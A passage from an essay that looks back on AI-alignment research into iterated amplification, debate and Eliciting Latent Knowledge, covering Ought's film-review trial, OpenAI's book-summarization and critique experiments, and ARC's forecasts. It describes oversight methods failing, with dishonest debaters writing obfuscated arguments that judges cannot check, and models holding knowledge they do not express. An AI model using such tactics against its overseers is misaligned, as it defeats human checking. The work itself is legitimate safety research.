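1. An expert reads a review by Roger Ebert and writes a claim about it that is either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false.
2. The expert argues for the claim either way, using subclaims and short quotations from the review.
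3. A second expert adds quotations that count against the argument.
4. Each judge sees one step of the argument and estimates how likely it is to hold. At least four judges rate every step.
5. The claim passes only if all its steps do.

Judges who saw only the claim guessed correctly on 20 of 51 reviews, which is no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method classified 69 percent of 49 claims correctly. It accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

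Even this modest result depends on how Ought combined the judges' estimates. The researchers chose the settings after seeing the data, and two other settings they report gave 59 and 55 percent, compared with 51 percent for calling every claim false. Ought called the method brittle because judges disagreed so much about individual steps.

Some of the mistakes came from splitting the text. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the words "rich kids" and "brats", which suggest teenagers. The full review makes it fairly clear that the activists are older, partly by mentioning that one is a college graduate, but no short quotation was enough to correct the impression. A judge who had read the whole page would probably have noticed the error.

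The arguments had only about four steps on average, so the trial provides little evidence about deep trees. But its results make the earlier voting calculation for HCH look optimistic, because the calculation assumed each person would be wrong only 1 percent of the time. Trained judges might do better than these participants, and Ought had several ideas for improving the instructions and the rebuttals.

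### Summarizing whole books

The largest experiment came from OpenAI, where Christiano and Jan Leike managed the team. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) describe their method in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* as a specific version of iterated amplification. They used GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time.

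A fixed rule cuts the book into sections, and the model summarizes each one. It then summarizes groups of these summaries, repeating until only one is left. Each step makes the text about five to ten times shorter. People train the model by writing summaries or choosing the better of two, and they judge each summary only against the text it was made from. Someone checking the final summary can therefore read a few lower-level summaries instead of the book. Having people read whole books would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

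For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best large model got a 6 for a little over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for a little over 15 percent. A few were about as good as human-written summaries, but the model's summaries were much worse on average, and many read like lists of events.

Splitting the book caused some of these problems. When a man asks for the heroine's hand in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, the model reported a proposal of marriage, although the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance. A slow build-up of resentment can also disappear if each sign of it is too small to include in a chapter summary.

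Training higher in the tree was disappointing too. Models trained only on the first small part of the tree did about as well as models trained on all of it, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues suspect that errors build up from level to level and that their choice of training tasks may have mattered. Amplification needs the higher levels to keep adding something, so this is a bad sign, but the evidence isn't conclusive because it comes from one project with an improvised training schedule.

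The team also left out distillation. They never trained a model to go directly from a book to its summary, because that would have required a much longer context window and saved little computation. The experiment therefore didn't test the step where amplification's safety argument looks weakest. Models can now read a whole book at once, which removes one reason for splitting it, but a person who hasn't read the book still needs help to judge the summary.

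### Criticism that a model can't put into words

A simpler form of assistance worked better. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in short summaries. For example, when a summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, the model wrote that it should mention that the setting is a video game. People who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. In summaries that other people had written to mislead, readers with critiques found the intended flaws 50 percent more often.

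Saunders and colleagues also had the same models classify whether a summary contained any flaw, so that they could compare what a model could detect with what it could explain. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them showed no clear trend of narrowing. They conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't express.

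This comes close to measuring the problem in ELK. The same model learned both tasks, so it should have had the same knowledge available for critiquing as for detecting. But detection may rely partly on learned patterns, and a model that recognizes what bad summaries usually look like may be unable to identify a specific flaw. Barnes and Christiano had expected this kind of knowledge to be a problem for debate.

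### What developers use now

Amplification proposes that people choose the subquestions and that a single model then learns to give the combined answers by itself. None of these projects tried all of this. The puzzles involved no people, Ought's trial involved no model, and the book project split the task by a fixed rule and did no distillation. Amplification has certainly not produced a system at the scale Christiano had in mind, but it has not failed a full test either.

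Some parts of amplification have lasted longer than others. In 2023, Christiano said that breaking up tasks was a core part of the default approach to alignment at all the labs. More recently, the training of DeepSeekMath-V2 used models as critics, a method much closer to debate than to amplification. The newer debate protocols are further from practical use.

### Why the work slowed down

Researchers who worked on amplification give several reasons for moving away from it. Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscated arguments might limit amplification as well as debate, and Christiano turned to ELK because he expected the worst difficulties to remain even if amplification worked well.

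Ought's reasons are less clear. Its researchers had hoped to move from two-level arguments to five-level ones, and from single reviews to whole collections of books. Wei Dai, a longtime commenter on alignment proposals, later responded to Owain Evans's (2020) post *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* by asking whether it was the final update and what had happened, but the thread contains no answer. Ought later published a software library and tutorial for factored cognition with language models, so it hadn't given up on the general idea.

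Dai raised the question again in the 2023 discussion of OpenAI's plans. He guessed that obfuscated arguments had made people less optimistic, or that researchers elsewhere had left the subject to OpenAI and DeepMind in order to work on more neglected problems.

Leike didn't understand why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds, since he had never seen a good reason to expect these methods to scale forever. He guessed that few people wanted to do more toy tasks or experiments without AI, and that language models hadn't been good enough for much beyond writing critiques. He also said that most people working on the subject didn't post much on the forums Dai read.

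Christiano agreed that most people hadn't chosen their priorities because of obfuscated arguments, though he still considered them a large part of the obstacle to scaling debate or amplification indefinitely. He thought many people were still working on decomposition, mostly inside the labs because it benefits from large models. His main regret was that trying it with GPT-3 had been premature.

Christiano's account of his own choices is better evidence than a guess about the field, and it fits the experiments. GPT-3 struggled with the upper levels of a book summary and was far from able to write an obfuscated argument that could defeat an expert. The theoretical limit seems to have changed what Christiano and Barnes worked on, while weak models probably held back the practical work.

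### Older versions of the ELK problem

Years of work on amplification evidently led Christiano to ELK. The ELK report gives direct evidence of this influence. When it explains why ARC chose the problem, it lists nine earlier pieces of work on obstacles to amplification and debate, including the 2018 papers on both methods and work on informed oversight, obfuscated arguments, and plans for making an assisted person more reliable and harder to attack than the models assisting them.

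Christiano and colleagues write that anyone who thinks ELK is important should give significant credit to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who were interested in it long before ARC was. The earliest account they know of is *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which appeared about five years before Christiano's first post on HCH. The paper is about what should happen to an agent's goals when it replaces its model of the world with a better one. For example, if the goal was about diamonds and the new model contains only atoms, there has to be some way to relate diamonds to atoms.

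Yudkowsky had also described a failure nearly the same as the human simulator, which he called "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". If a person labels examples for an AI by pressing a button, the best way to predict the button presses is to model the person, including any mistakes, and not just the thing they are trying to point out. Yudkowsky worried mainly about those mistakes, while the ELK report concentrates on the case where the labels are perfect and two different reporters still fit them.

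John Wentworth's "pointers problem", which is to determine what things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in an agent's model, is closer still. Christiano and colleagues call it essentially equivalent to ontology identification. Even their game between a builder and a breaker resembles a method Yudkowsky described in 2015 for foreseeing difficulties.

ARC mainly made the problem more precise. It asked only for answers to simple questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, whereas older discussions were often about finding a translation good enough for unfamiliar situations. ARC also stated the problem for networks trained by gradient descent, although Christiano and colleagues consider this mostly a difference in framing.

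Two parts of ELK seem to come from amplification. One is the requirement that an honest model need few more resources than the ordinary one, which had been a condition of Christiano's plans for years. The other is the argument that honest and capable assistants still wouldn't be enough, which makes sense only as a reply to a plan that relies on such assistants. Without amplification, people would still have asked how to match an AI's concepts to human ones, but they might not have asked whether better human oversight could do it.

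The same caution applies to the other ideas. The theorems about debate rely on decades of work on interactive proofs. Wu and colleagues trace task decomposition to papers from 1992 and 1993. When Leike and others proposed recursive reward modeling in 2018, Christiano said it fitted his framework but that they had developed it mostly independently. He expected people to train AI systems roughly this way even if they never read anything he wrote. He had meant amplification more as a tool for analysis than as a claim to priority.

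### Do concepts count as a payoff?

Researchers whose program fails to produce a working method can almost always say that it produced concepts. That claim is more convincing if other people have used the concepts to discover something they would otherwise have missed.

The obfuscated arguments problem does best by this standard. Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with recognizing years earlier that a debater may lack the computation to play well. Their own contribution was to show that a dishonest person could often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language, with an argument that looked much like an honest one. This gave theorists a specific problem to work on, which led to new protocols from 2023 onwards and to a proof in 2026 that no protocol of a certain kind can efficiently check fragile arguments. Knowing about the problem is useful even if nobody ever deploys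 debate, because a developer might otherwise have trusted a judge to check a huge argument by following one path through it.

ELK has also given researchers outside ARC a useful, hard question to test their probes against, namely whether a probe reports the truth or only what a person would believe. But much of the credit for that question belongs to the earlier work at MIRI.

No developer is known to rely on any of these ideas to keep a powerful system safe. The theorems depend on conditions that experiments haven't shown to hold for the questions people care about most.

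The ideas also spread through a small group of people. William Saunders worked on Ought's film-review trial, built the web interface for OpenAI's debates between people, and was a lead author of the paper on critiques. Jeff Wu was a lead author of both the critique paper and the book paper, and advised on the debate work. Mark Xu took part in the debates before he co-wrote the ELK report. Such overlap spreads ideas well, but it makes their spread weaker evidence of their value, since people naturally build on their own and their colleagues' work. The later debate proofs are better evidence, though Irving helped write several of them.

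Most of this might have happened without amplification. Methods for playing board games already used the same training loop by 2017, complexity theorists had the tools for debate, and MIRI had raised the central question of ELK. Christiano's remarks support this view for the training loop, but less so for obfuscated arguments, which the researchers found only after more than a year of trying to make debate work with people. Someone else could have noticed the problem, but only by taking a similar plan seriously enough to test it.

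Work on amplification cost little money by the standards of AI research. The bigger sacrifice was probably the time of a few researchers who could have worked on something else, and nobody can say what they would have found. The negative result alone seems to justify that time. ELK is a weaker justification, because amplification supplied only part of it.

### The forecasts of 2021

The ELK report made several predictions that can now be checked against what happened. The two with probabilities were Christiano's own, and the report says its authors had different views.

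| Expected in December 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|
| A 25 percent chance of major progress within a year that would change the picture | ARC published its first paper on heuristic arguments in 2022, but had no training method that solved ELK |
| Significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard | ARC changed its approach, but found neither a solution nor a counterexample that clearly captured the difficulty |
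| A 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution is possible | Nobody has found one or shown that none exists |
| If progress stops, the problem will look very different by then | ARC now works mainly on estimating what networks do on average, and no longer on training a reporter |

Whether the first prediction came true depends on what counts as major progress. The work on heuristic arguments changed what ARC did, but it grew out of an idea already in the ELK report and did not bring a solution within reach, so the prediction seems not to have come true. This counts only slightly against Christiano, who gave such progress a 25 percent chance. A forecast of 5 percent would have done better, but a single outcome favors it over his by a factor of only about 1.3.

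The prediction for the end of 2022 looks worse, because the authors were optimistic about it and had allowed for two kinds of success. Several of their techniques already seemed to handle the simplest version of the problem, they weren't sure that any fundamental difficulty remained, and they expected rapid progress to continue.

Five years without a solution should lower the 50 percent figure somewhat. Someone who agreed with it in 2021, and thought that a solution, if one existed, had a 40 percent chance of being found within five years, should now put it at about 38 percent. If they had expected the search to take decades, their estimate should hardly have changed.

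Christiano's 2026 estimates sound more pessimistic, but they concern different questions, such as whether ARC will reach its goals in time. A worst-case solution to ELK could exist even if ARC finds it too late to matter.
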